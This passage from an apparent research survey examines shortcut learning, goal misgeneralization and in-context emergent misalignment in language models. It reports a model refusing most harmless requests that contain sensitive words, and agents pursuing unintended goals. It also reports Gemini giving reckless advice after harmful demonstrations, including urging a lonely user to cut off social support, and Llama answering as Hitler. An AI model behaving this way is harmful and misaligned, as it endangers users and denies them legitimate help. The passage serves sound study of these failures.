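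However, an unintended shortcut can also be a simple rule based on one feature, such as "answer entailment if all the words are shared." A model that tends to learn simple rules will avoid weak shortcuts like shape in this example, but it may be more likely to adopt a shortcut that fits every demonstration.

### Why the usual training produces shortcuts

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tried to train an in-context learner that resists shortcuts. The task in their main dataset, Waterbirds, is to distinguish waterbirds, mostly pictured against water, from landbirds, mostly pictured against land. An existing image model first turned each picture into 768 numbers. The learner was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 80 million weights. It received up to 512 labelled pictures, 90% of them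 with a matching background, and then classified another. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the learner does worst.

The usual way to train such a learner is to repeatedly draw the labelled pictures and the query (the picture to classify) from the same data. This causes two problems. First, the task never changes, so the network can learn in its weights what waterbirds look like and ignore the labelled pictures. Increasing the number of labelled pictures from 4 to 512 did not improve its worst-group accuracy, which went from 87.0% to 84.8%. Second, the background predicts the query's label just as well as it predicts the labels of the other pictures, so training rewards the network for using it.

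The researchers changed the training sequences to deal with both problems. To prevent memorisation, they shuffled the 768 numbers into a new order for each sequence and used that order for every picture in it. The network then had to infer from the labelled pictures which numbers mattered. To make the background useless, they drew the queries equally from all four combinations of bird and background, but kept bird and background correlated in the labelled pictures. They also put a query after every labelled picture and hid it from the rest of the sequence, so that training covered every number of examples up to the full set.

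The table shows worst-group accuracy with 512 examples. For the second row, the researchers added a strong background signal to the 768 numbers. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's sex. In MNLI, the task is to recognise contradictions and the shortcut is a word such as "never" in the hypothesis.

| Task | Usual training (%) | Shuffling only (%) | Balanced queries only (%) | Both (%) |
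|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 92.6 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Waterbirds, strong background | 82.0 | 77.5 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| CelebA | 26.2 | 26.0 | 27.5 | 68.5 |
| MNLI | 84.1 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 87.7 |

On Waterbirds with a strong background and on CelebA, only combining balanced queries with shuffling helped. Balanced queries alone can't teach a network to learn robustly from examples it doesn't use, and shuffling alone makes the network use the examples but still rewards the shortcut. On ordinary Waterbirds, shuffling was enough, probably because the image model's outputs contained little information about the background. A simple classifier trained on 512 of those outputs could identify the bird about 95% of the time but the background only about 65%. On MNLI, the combination was no better than shuffling alone.

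Every column used the same network and only the training sequences differed, so the comparison is causal evidence of their effect. The combination also beat GroupDRO, a standard training method that minimizes loss on the worst-performing group. GroupDRO scored 86.9% on the strong-background version and 61.5% on CelebA.

Ordinary pretraining is more like the first column than the last, because the next word of a document comes from the same source as the words before it. If a shortcut predicts the answers in such text, pretraining rewards the model for using it. But pretraining covers far more tasks than Waterbirds, so memorising a single one is much less useful.

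### How far the fix carries over

The learner trained on Waterbirds with both changes told pairs of bird species apart 99.7% of the time on new tasks without shortcuts, given 100 examples. But on the strong-background version, which it hadn't trained on, it got every picture with a matching background right and every picture with a mismatched one wrong.

The network also failed when the labels in its examples described the background instead of the bird. Its accuracy was 54.4%, and rose only to 58.5% when the bird no longer predicted the label. Measurements of its activations showed that information about the background decreased from layer to layer. So the network had apparently learned to discard the backgrounds in Waterbirds, not to detect shortcuts in general. Premise 4 is therefore true of this network, but only for that shortcut.

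More varied training helped up to a point. Harutyunyan and colleagues built many two-class tasks from 191 categories in iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs. In each task, they created a different shortcut by overwriting some of the numbers that represented about a tenth of the pictures in each class with those of pictures from the other class. The best version of the learner, which also received the value of the shortcut feature for each example as input, scored 99.1% on pictures that contradicted the shortcut and came from categories not in its training data.

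With 256 examples, this learner's worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds but only 2.3% on the strong-background version, where GroupDRO scored 78.6%. When the researchers gradually strengthened the background signal, the learner could handle it until it reached about 40% of the pictures' average magnitude. A learner trained with balanced queries but no shuffling did much better on the strong-background version, at 63.8%, and the researchers don't know why.

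Variety in training doesn't guarantee that a general method will last, either. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. When the set was of intermediate size, a network could first learn a general method and later switch to recognising the processes it had trained on.

The balanced queries also have a practical drawback, because someone has to know what the shortcut is and label it in the training data to construct them. Artificial shortcuts avoid the labelling, but these results suggest they protect only against shortcuts that resemble them.

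### From frequency to position to the right answer

Chan (a different Chan), Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining text in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained language models with 163 million weights on about a billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with sentences stating which of two countries is larger. Throughout training, they tested the models on questions about these comparisons, with each pair of countries in both orders.

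A model can answer such a question by comparing the countries' areas, but it can also name the country it has read about more often. This shortcut is useful because larger countries tend to get more mentions. It fails for France and Brazil, since Brazil is larger but the text the researchers drew on mentions France about three times as often. A third strategy is to always choose the country in the same position, first or last. To find out which strategy a model was using, the researchers predicted its choices from frequency, position and true area, and measured how much worse the predictions became when each factor was left out.

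The researchers first varied the share of comparison sentences in the training text. All the models began by choosing the more frequent country. With no comparison sentences or only 0.01%, they then switched to choosing by position and kept doing so. With 0.1%, they chose by position for a shorter time, then began to use area after about 2,500 training steps. With 1%, they went straight from frequency to area. They could answer questions about pairs missing from the comparison sentences, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

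The researchers also varied how often the text mentioned each country. When all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase was much weaker and the models learned to use area sooner. This is causal evidence that the choice of training text affects which shortcut a model uses. It is slightly weaker evidence that frequency itself has this effect, because evening out the mentions meant choosing different documents, which also changed the subject matter.

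The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of ordinary language models with public training data and saved copies from throughout pretraining. The researchers tested the 32-billion-weight model on nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions. In the earliest copy, frequency best explained the model's choices in 15 of the 18 cases, including eight of the nine where it had to pick the smaller or earlier item and the more frequent name is usually wrong. Later in pretraining, position often became the best explanation. At one point, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the model chose the second name in both orders for 72.5% of the pairs.

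On the countries question, the models with 13 and 32 billion weights eventually learned to compare areas, while those with 1 and 7 billion never did. This evidence is correlational, as Chan, Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't change OLMo-2's training data. But it agrees with the controlled experiments, so it's plausible that a model's prior favours a shortcut until the model has enough capacity and enough relevant text to learn something better. Even then, the shortcut may not disappear completely. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent country.

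### When the training data also fit two rules

In the comparison task, the shortcut sometimes gives the wrong answer, so training gradually penalises it. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) studies what happens when two rules agree on every training document. The documents are in an artificial language, but they work like a memo that lists a meeting in room 4 several times, then in room 9 once, and ends with a question about which room it is in. The intended rule is to give the most recent value. But the old value always appears several times and the new one only once, so "give the rarest value" works just as well.

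The researchers varied how often the old value appeared (3 to 16 times) and how far the last update was from the question. For each of 25 combinations, they trained three networks with 26 million weights each. The three differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. All 75 networks answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time.

To find out which rule a network used, the researchers changed all but one mention of the old value to the new value. In the memo, this would make room 9 the common value and room 4 the rare one, but room 9 would still be the right answer. If the network relies on rarity, the edit should shift its answer towards room 4. For one combination, the edit had this effect in 10% of documents with one seed, 48% with another and 98% with the third. The three networks differed by more than 30 percentage points in 13 of the 25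 combinations.

The training data did influence the average. The share of documents in which the edit moved the network towards the old value rose from 48% with 3 repetitions to 96% with 12, then fell to 88% with 16. The data more reliably affected when the networks abandoned a cruder shortcut, copying whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. With 3 repetitions, they abandoned it after an average of 4,200 to 6,100 steps, depending on the seed, and with 12 after only about 400.

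Before that point, the same edit often gave misleading results, because it seemed to show how a network weighed repeated values when the network wasn't yet looking them up. In one case, the result reversed thousands of steps after the network had learned to look values up, although its accuracy didn't change.

Pretraining data, like demonstrations, can therefore be underspecified, and more data of the same kind won't determine which rule a model prefers. Real text probably contains some cases that separate most pairs of rules, but for some pairs they may be too rare to matter. A preference measured in one released model might then be due to chance in its training run, and a second model trained on the same text could have the opposite preference.

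## Judging whether a capability generalizes for the intended reason

The 75 networks that Liao and Liang trained were right at least 99.9% of the time, yet they followed different rules. Accuracy doesn't show why a model is right when the shortcut and the intended feature agree on every test item. A model answers *for the intended reason* if its answer would change when the intended feature changes and stay the same when only the shortcut changes.

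A model that has learned the intended feature must respond to that feature, and its answers must not change with the shortcut. Both conditions are necessary, because a program that always answers "yes" meets the second without meeting the first.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal version of the requirement that the shortcut make no difference. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the shortcut had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* if

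f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

For example, a model that judges sentiment should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". Veitch and colleagues' definition leaves whoever uses the model to decide which features count as shortcuts, since a film's genre might be a reasonable clue to a reviewer's opinion in one application but not in another.

Perfect invariance to a shortcut is an unrealistic standard for most models, because changing the shortcut can change other features too. Making two sentences share fewer words, for instance, usually requires substituting synonyms, which can also change the length or tone. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is perfectly invariant only if it ignores everything the shortcut influences. Measuring how much a model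 depends on a shortcut is therefore more useful than testing for perfect invariance.

### An estimate from two accuracies

Suppose two models take a yes-or-no test in which a known shortcut gives the right answer on half the items and the wrong answer on the rest.

| | Shortcut right (%) | Shortcut wrong (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 65 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Assume that a model follows the shortcut on a share *s* of the items and otherwise uses the intended rule, with accuracy *a*. Then

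accuracy where the shortcut is right = s + (1 − s) × a

accuracy where the shortcut is wrong = (1 − s) × a

The difference between the two accuracies is s. For Model A, s is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30, and a is 0.65/0.70, or about 0.93. For Model B, s is 0 and a is 0.80. On ordinary data where the shortcut is right 90% of the time, Model A would score 92% and Model B 80%, so the model that uses the shortcut would look better on an ordinary test.

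The estimate assumes that the items in both halves are equally hard and that the model follows the shortcut equally often in both. It also assumes that whether the model follows the shortcut on an item is independent of whether the intended rule would have worked there, and that the model has no general bias towards one answer. This last assumption is risky for HANS, because the shared-words rule always gives the answer "entailment", so a model biased towards that answer seems to follow the rule.

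In the HANS scores that Mueller and colleagues measured, GPT-4's 97% and 64% give a plausible s of 0.33, but text-davinci-001's 56% and 82% give minus 0.26, which is impossible for a share. That model probably leaned towards answering "not entailment". One can check for this by adding pairs that share few words and seeing whether the model favours the same answer on them.

Psychologists have used this kind of calculation for decades. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, reviews its history, including its use on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may itself name a different colour. Reading the word is the shortcut. The estimated influence of word reading was 0.56 when most words matched their colours and 0.30 when most didn't, while the estimate for colour naming hardly changed (0.84 and 0.88). The method therefore detected a change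 in reliance on the shortcut without misreporting it as a change in ability. But critics found that the two estimates are often correlated, which casts doubt on the assumption that the processes are independent.

The order of the processes matters too. The equations above let the shortcut go first and use the intended rule on what remains. In *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, a study of how people take another person's viewpoint, the order is reversed, so the automatic process matters only when the deliberate one fails. Applied to the two models, this gives

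share decided by the intended rule = accuracy where the shortcut is right − error rate where it is wrong

which is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 for Model A and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for Model B. Dividing the same error rate by the remaining 0.40 gives the share of the other items on which the model sides with the shortcut.

| Assumed order | Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut first | Share of items decided by the shortcut | 0.30 | 0 |
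| Shortcut first | Accuracy of the intended rule on the rest | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Intended rule first | Share of items decided by the intended rule | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Intended rule first | Share of the rest answered as the shortcut would | 0.875 | 0.50 |

If Model A applies the shortcut before the intended rule, it is better at the intended task than Model B. If it applies the intended rule first, the two models are equally good at the task and differ only in how they answer when the rule fails. We can't tell from the accuracies which order is correct. Some earlier results fit the second order better, since one-sided demonstrations barely hurt performance on WinoBias sentences whose grammar determined the answer. Under either order, Model A's 30-point difference between the two halves of the test is evidence that it uses the shortcut, provided the halves are equally hard and the model doesn't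 favor one answer in general.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a real case with a much larger difference. The researchers took 150 harmful requests and generated 150 harmless ones that kept the same sensitive words. The shortcut is to refuse whenever those words appear. After standard reinforcement learning, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights refused 98.67% of the harmful requests and 94.67% of the harmless ones. It was right on only 5.33% of the harmless requests, so s is about 0.93. a is 0.80, but this means little because it depends on the equivalent of only ten requests. A model that refused nearly everything would also get these scores, and ruling that out would require testing harmless requests *without* the sensitive words.

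### Other explanations of a small gap

The lack of a gap between the two halves doesn't prove that Model B answers for the intended reason, since it might be guessing on some items. A pure guesser's s is also 0, and only its low a distinguishes it from a model that uses the intended feature. One check is to edit the intended feature so that the right answer changes. A guesser's answers change no more often after these edits than after edits that don't change the right answer.

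Opposite errors can also cancel out in the accuracy figures. Suppose each test item has two versions with the same correct answer, and the shortcut points to that answer in only one of them. Model B could get both versions right on 80% of the items and both wrong on the rest. It could also get both right on 60%, only the version that fits the shortcut right on 20%, and only the other version right on 20%. Its accuracy on each version is 80% in both cases, but in the second case the shortcut changes its answer on 40% of the items. For Model A, that share must be between 30% and 40%, so Model B could be just as sensitive to the shortcut.

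Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that statistical independence between a model's answers and the shortcut does not alone limit how often changing the shortcut would change an answer. In the extreme case, a model copies the shortcut on half of the items and reverses it on the other half, so every answer depends on the shortcut but the averages show no dependence.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a shortcut by editing the shortcut in each item and counting how many answers change. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of models that predict people's susceptibility to misinformation, calls the share of changed answers the flip rate. On one test set, the flip rate was 11% for a fully fine-tuned Qwen model and zero for a version with only its output layer trained.

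Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a different measure in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They have a second language model edit the shortcut, for example by changing the gender in a biography when the task is to identify the person's occupation. Then they average the resulting shifts in the log-odds of the tested model's answer. Opposite shifts cancel, so the average can miss an effect that the flip rate would detect.

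The same edits can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without retraining the model. Matton and colleagues average the model's predictions over the edited versions, so the shortcut's original value no longer matters. In tests of six language models on two text-classification benchmarks, this often worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the shortcut didn't predict the label. But the method requires knowing the shortcut in advance and editing it without changing anything else that matters.

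### A different shortcut

A model may also avoid one shortcut by using another that works on both test sets. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data but left out entailed pairs with passive premises, BERT scored 0% on the omitted type. The training data still contained many non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". That rule would have looked like an understanding of grammar on a test with only non-entailed passives.

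One way to detect such rules is to remove the information that the intended rule needs. If a model can still answer correctly, something else in the items must predict the answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) applies this to multiple-choice tests by hiding the question and showing only the options. Earlier work had prompted models this way without fine-tuning them, and GoldenSwag seemed to have fewer shortcuts than the older test HellaSwag. But in the new study, classifiers fine-tuned on the options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The prompted models had missed a predictive pattern, so a model's failure to answer without the question is weak evidence that a test has no shortcuts.

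A capable model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly without seeing the question may have worked out from the options what it must have been, rather than used a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore distinguishes between ways of succeeding. Asking for a written answer avoids much of this difficulty. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than they did without options.

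A low score on a challenge set may come from a flaw in the set itself. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) describes a test for this, which is to train the model on a small part of the challenge set. If its challenge score rises and its ordinary score holds steady, the original training data probably lacked the necessary examples. This happened when Zhang and colleagues added PAWS pairs to QQP. If the ordinary score falls, the challenge set may have quirks, such as too many items with one label.

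### Test items in the training data

HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019, so newer models may have trained on them. Developers try to remove test items from training data, mostly by searching for matching text. These searches miss *semantic duplicates*, which pose the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in all the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, and in 1% of its pretraining data.

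They found semantic duplicates for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for about 76% of those in CodeForces, another programming test. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. Even when duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training items, roughly the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related detective test didn't rise, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR, but this evidence is weak because Olmo 3 was close to chance on the detective test.

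These results make leakage harder to rule out. Because HANS is built from templates, it's easy to generate new pairs with different nouns and verbs, and a model that had memorised the old pairs should do worse on the new ones. But on MuSR, training on some items helped with others that the model hadn't seen. Training on old HANS pairs could likewise help a model with new pairs from the same templates, so a better check uses new templates or a different kind of test for the same grammatical skill. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't test HANS, so their results don't show that leakage has inflated HANS scores.

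### When nobody knows the right answers

Comparing accuracies requires correct labels, which people can't always provide. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested methods for getting true answers out of a model without correct labels for the task in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They reserved the test items' correct labels for scoring. For the experiments on competing features, they used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with no training after pretraining.

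| Dataset | What the prompt asks | Competing feature |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | Which of two solutions is more correct? | A professor's agreement, unusual punctuation or a change of tense |
| LIAR (political statements) | Is the statement factually correct? | Whether it is left-wing |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | Is the comment sexually explicit? | Whether it is toxic |

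In the maths problems, the researchers attached the competing feature to one of the two solutions at random, so it did not indicate which was correct. When the feature was the professor's agreement, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the feature was punctuation, and within 2 points when it was tense.

The prompting methods included zero-shot prompts and "bootstrapped" few-shot prompts, in which the model labels some examples, uses them as demonstrations to label more, and repeats the process. On LIAR, answers from both kinds of prompt matched political leaning better than factual correctness, even though the prompts specified factual correctness. On Civil Comments, bootstrapped prompting was the only method whose answers clearly matched the requested feature better than toxicity.

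The other methods used *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations instead of its written answer. One kind looks for a pattern in the activations that gives opposite, confident scores to a claim marked true and the same claim marked false. Researchers train another kind on easy labelled examples, here number comparisons, hoping it will carry over to harder questions. On LIAR, only certain combinations of many probes matched factual correctness more closely than political leaning. On Civil Comments, all the probes matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, the requested feature.

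Both approaches have the problem of underspecified demonstrations. Bootstrapped demonstrations use the model's own labels, so they can't correct a preference that produced those labels. A probe that looks for opposite scores could find "left-wing" as easily as "true", since a statement can't be both left-wing and not left-wing.

The maths results are the most convincing because the same problems without the added feature provide a baseline. The LIAR results are harder to interpret, since a model of this size may lack the knowledge to classify a politician's claim as true or false. It would then rely on whatever feature it could detect, as the original GPT-3 may have done with entailment. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow the feature that is most "salient" to the model, but they infer salience largely from which feature the methods followed, so this mostly restates the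 result. They also warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody has listed

Measuring reliance on a shortcut requires knowing what to look for, and *UNMASK* automates the search. Its pipeline gives GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels and asks for superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The pipeline then keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. On MNLI, this filter reduced 625 candidates to 10, including two that researchers already knew about, shared words and negation.

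The next step tests whether the model uses a pattern found in the data. GPT-4o edits a sentence pair to remove the pattern while preserving the right answer, and a second language model checks the edit. If the tested model's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls reliably, *UNMASK* counts the pattern as a shortcut that the model uses. Fine-tuned BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing the overlap from pairs that share more than two words had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average.

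The tenth pattern was "always" or a similar word in the premise and "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. It had the strongest link to a label of all ten. *UNMASK* treats it as an example of a correlation that neither model used, but that conclusion is premature because the test had only 27 usable pairs and little statistical power. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 7 points, a drop as large as those for some of the confirmed patterns.

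The edits are also imperfect. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 inference edits preserved the right answer. An edit that changes the right answer can lower the model's probability for the old label even if the model uses no shortcut, which would exaggerate the shortcut's measured effect. *UNMASK* also often removes several patterns at once, so an effect attributed to one pattern may be partly due to another.

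The pipeline also can't determine whether a pattern is a shortcut. On Civil Comments, it found three patterns that the dataset's identity labels don't cover. The pattern with the largest effect was the use of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Those words are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so a model that responds to them may be working as its designers intended.

*UNMASK* tests only fine-tuned models. The editing step should also work on a prompted model, as long as the model's answer probabilities are accessible. The search is less suitable, because it looks for patterns that predict labels in a particular dataset, and an inherited shortcut may come from unlabeled pretraining text. It also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a short program, such as a general writing style.

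### What a finite set of tests can establish

A sceptic can object that no finite set of tests excludes every shortcut, because some rules agree with the intended one on every test item and differ elsewhere. More tests eliminate some of these rules but never all. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* makes a similar point about language, where nobody can write examples of every possible phenomenon.

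The objection is correct, but it only rules out certainty that a model has no shortcuts at all. Tests can still limit how much a *named* shortcut matters. Suppose researchers edit one shortcut in n randomly chosen items and no answer changes. The highest flip rate compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 items, the limit is about 1%. *UNMASK*'s tenth pattern has 27 usable pairs, so its limit would be about 10.5% even if no answer had changed.

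Such a limit applies only to items like those in the test and assumes that the edits changed only the shortcut. For a prompted model, it also applies only to similar prompts, because one-sided demonstrations can greatly increase the model's reliance on a shortcut, as they did on the harder WinoBias sentences.

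## Judging which goal a model has taken from its examples

Examples can be ambiguous about which goal a model should pursue, just as they can be about how it should label a text. The standard illustration is CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated an earlier experiment in which the coin was always at the far right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin to the middle, the trained agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but going to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin, much as shape and position gave the same labels for the stars and moons.

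### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization entirely in terms of behaviour, so the model doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or slight fine-tuning, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of what its designers intended, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

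The condition about capability excludes models that break down. In another of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it can learn by following an expert. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot past every obstacle and kept losing points. Its skill at following made it score far worse than an agent that moves at random.

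It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks a goal or lacks the ability to reach it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have a goal but consistently fail to reach it because it lacks the ability. The same problem arose with the original GPT-3, which favoured shared words over entailment but may have been unable to judge entailment.

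The definition is also broad. Shah and colleagues apply it to image classifiers, including the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals, and describe that detector's misgeneralized goal as "detect hospital". BERT's failure on HANS might qualify too, since extra training data fixed it, although 30,000 sentence pairs is arguably more than "a little tuning". For classifiers like these, calling what the model learned a "goal" adds little to calling it a "shortcut".

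### Why Gopher asked "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues also found a case that involves only a prompt, using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. The prompt began by describing a computer that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and asks for any unknown values before giving the result. Ten example dialogues followed, each with an expression that had exactly two unknown variables. In one, the user asks for the value of q + f. The computer asks for q, is told 1, asks for f, is told 8, and answers 9.

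The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknown variables, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. They measured how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or with an answer. With one or three unknowns, it generally asked for each value and then answered, as intended. With no unknowns, it asked a question anyway. When asked for the value of 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" After the user typed "6", it correctly answered 8.

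At least three rules fit the ten dialogues. The table shows how many questions each one requires before the answer.

| Unknown variables | Ask for each unknown value | Always ask two questions | Ask for each unknown value, but always ask something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (all ten dialogues) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour with one and three unknowns rules out "always ask two questions". Its behaviour with no unknowns rules out the intended rule, which leaves only the rule in the last column. Shah and colleagues accordingly describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

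These demonstrations are underspecified about the goal rather than the label. The intended goal and Gopher's goal both predict every line of the ten dialogues, and only a dialogue with no unknown variables would distinguish them. The written description did distinguish them, since it mentioned expressions with no unknown variables, but it evidently had little effect on Gopher's behavior.

Gopher could do the arithmetic, since its final answer is right in all three dialogues without unknowns that Shah and colleagues print. By their definition, the direct test of capability would be to add an example without unknowns to the prompt and see whether Gopher then answered immediately.

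Misgeneralization can also occur when the training data distinguish the intended goal from the alternative. In a grid game, an agent earns points for apples, loses them when monsters catch it, and can collect shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were usually worth collecting. In longer episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Apples had always earned points in training and shields never had, so the training data contained evidence against valuing shields for their own sake, just as MNLI contains a few pairs that contradict the shared-words rule. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, stopped favouring shields once the monsters were gone. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position within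 the last fifth of the level was enough to avoid the problem.

### The same harmful advice as example and as evidence

Gopher's mistake was harmless and confined to one task. Examples in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, when models trained on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code, began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They call this *emergent misalignment*. Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights. They attribute this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

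But "following the context" could mean several things. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in two ways. In one, each piece was an assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question for the model to answer. In the other, the pieces were excerpts from documents for the model to consult. The researchers asked 64 questions, many unrelated to the advice. A second model scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

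Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with demonstrations than with documents for financial advice, and 31.6 points higher for sports advice. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. The researchers repeated the comparison with ten sets of advice per subject, and the difference had the same sign every time. If the framing made no difference, the chance of all ten differences in a subject having the same sign would be 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002.

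The effect also appeared on questions far from the subject of the advice. On the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, medicine and crime, the rates were 28.6% against 1.1% for finance and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model shown the demonstrations recommended cutting off the user's social support to force them to adapt. After the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people.

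The two versions differed in layout as well as in purpose, so Liu and colleagues varied these separately, using the financial advice.

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0 |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 68.0 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| Log of an assistant's answers, with the same instruction | 52.3 |

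A question-and-answer layout had no effect when the prompt labelled the pairs as bad examples or as other people's cases. Safe advice of the same length produced no misaligned answers, even with the instruction to continue. Misalignment therefore requires both harmful content and a cue to continue in the same way.

Eight reckless answers about money fit both the rule "give reckless advice about money" and the rule "give reckless advice about everything". Questions on other subjects show which rule a model is following, and Gemini followed the broader one roughly 30% of the time. This isn't goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense, because harmful answers never fitted the developers' goal. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain their results, since a model that complies with a request to continue harmful behaviour will behave harmfully.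 It is still unclear why the behaviour spread so far beyond the subject of the examples.

Misalignment doesn't spread in every model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between demonstrations and documents. Grok 4.1 continued harmful advice that appeared as its own earlier answers but mostly ignored the same text when it came from a tool. A system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced Gemini's misaligned answers from 40–56% to 0 of 105, even when the text included an instruction to continue.

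Harmless examples can have a similar effect and make the ambiguity clearer. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models questions and answers about Hitler's life that never named him, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. After about six of these, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 began answering as Hitler. Its average alignment score on 38 broader questions fell from about 91 to about 74. The examples fit both the goal of giving these answers to these questions and the goal of being the person they describe.

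Which of the two applies probably depends on the model's prior. Up to 90 examples about bird names, Israeli dishes or German cities produced essentially no change of character, and Berczi and colleagues suggest this is because the model learned no well-known character in pretraining that matches those examples.

### Goals trained into the weights

A goal can also come from reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to answer 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward for a correct final answer. In one version, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a label from a web index. The tag therefore correlated with searching, but it did not affect whether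 a search was necessary.

The researchers then gave the model school-level maths problems with and without the tag. The table shows how often the model searched, and its accuracy when the tag was present.

| Training | Searches without tag (%) | Searches with tag (%) | Accuracy with tag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.1 | 86.6 |
| No tags | 0.1 | 1.5 | 86.8 |
| Tag on every factual question | 0.9 | 40.1 | 83.0 |
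| Same, with a penalty for needless tool calls | 0.2 | 0.2 | 92.8 |

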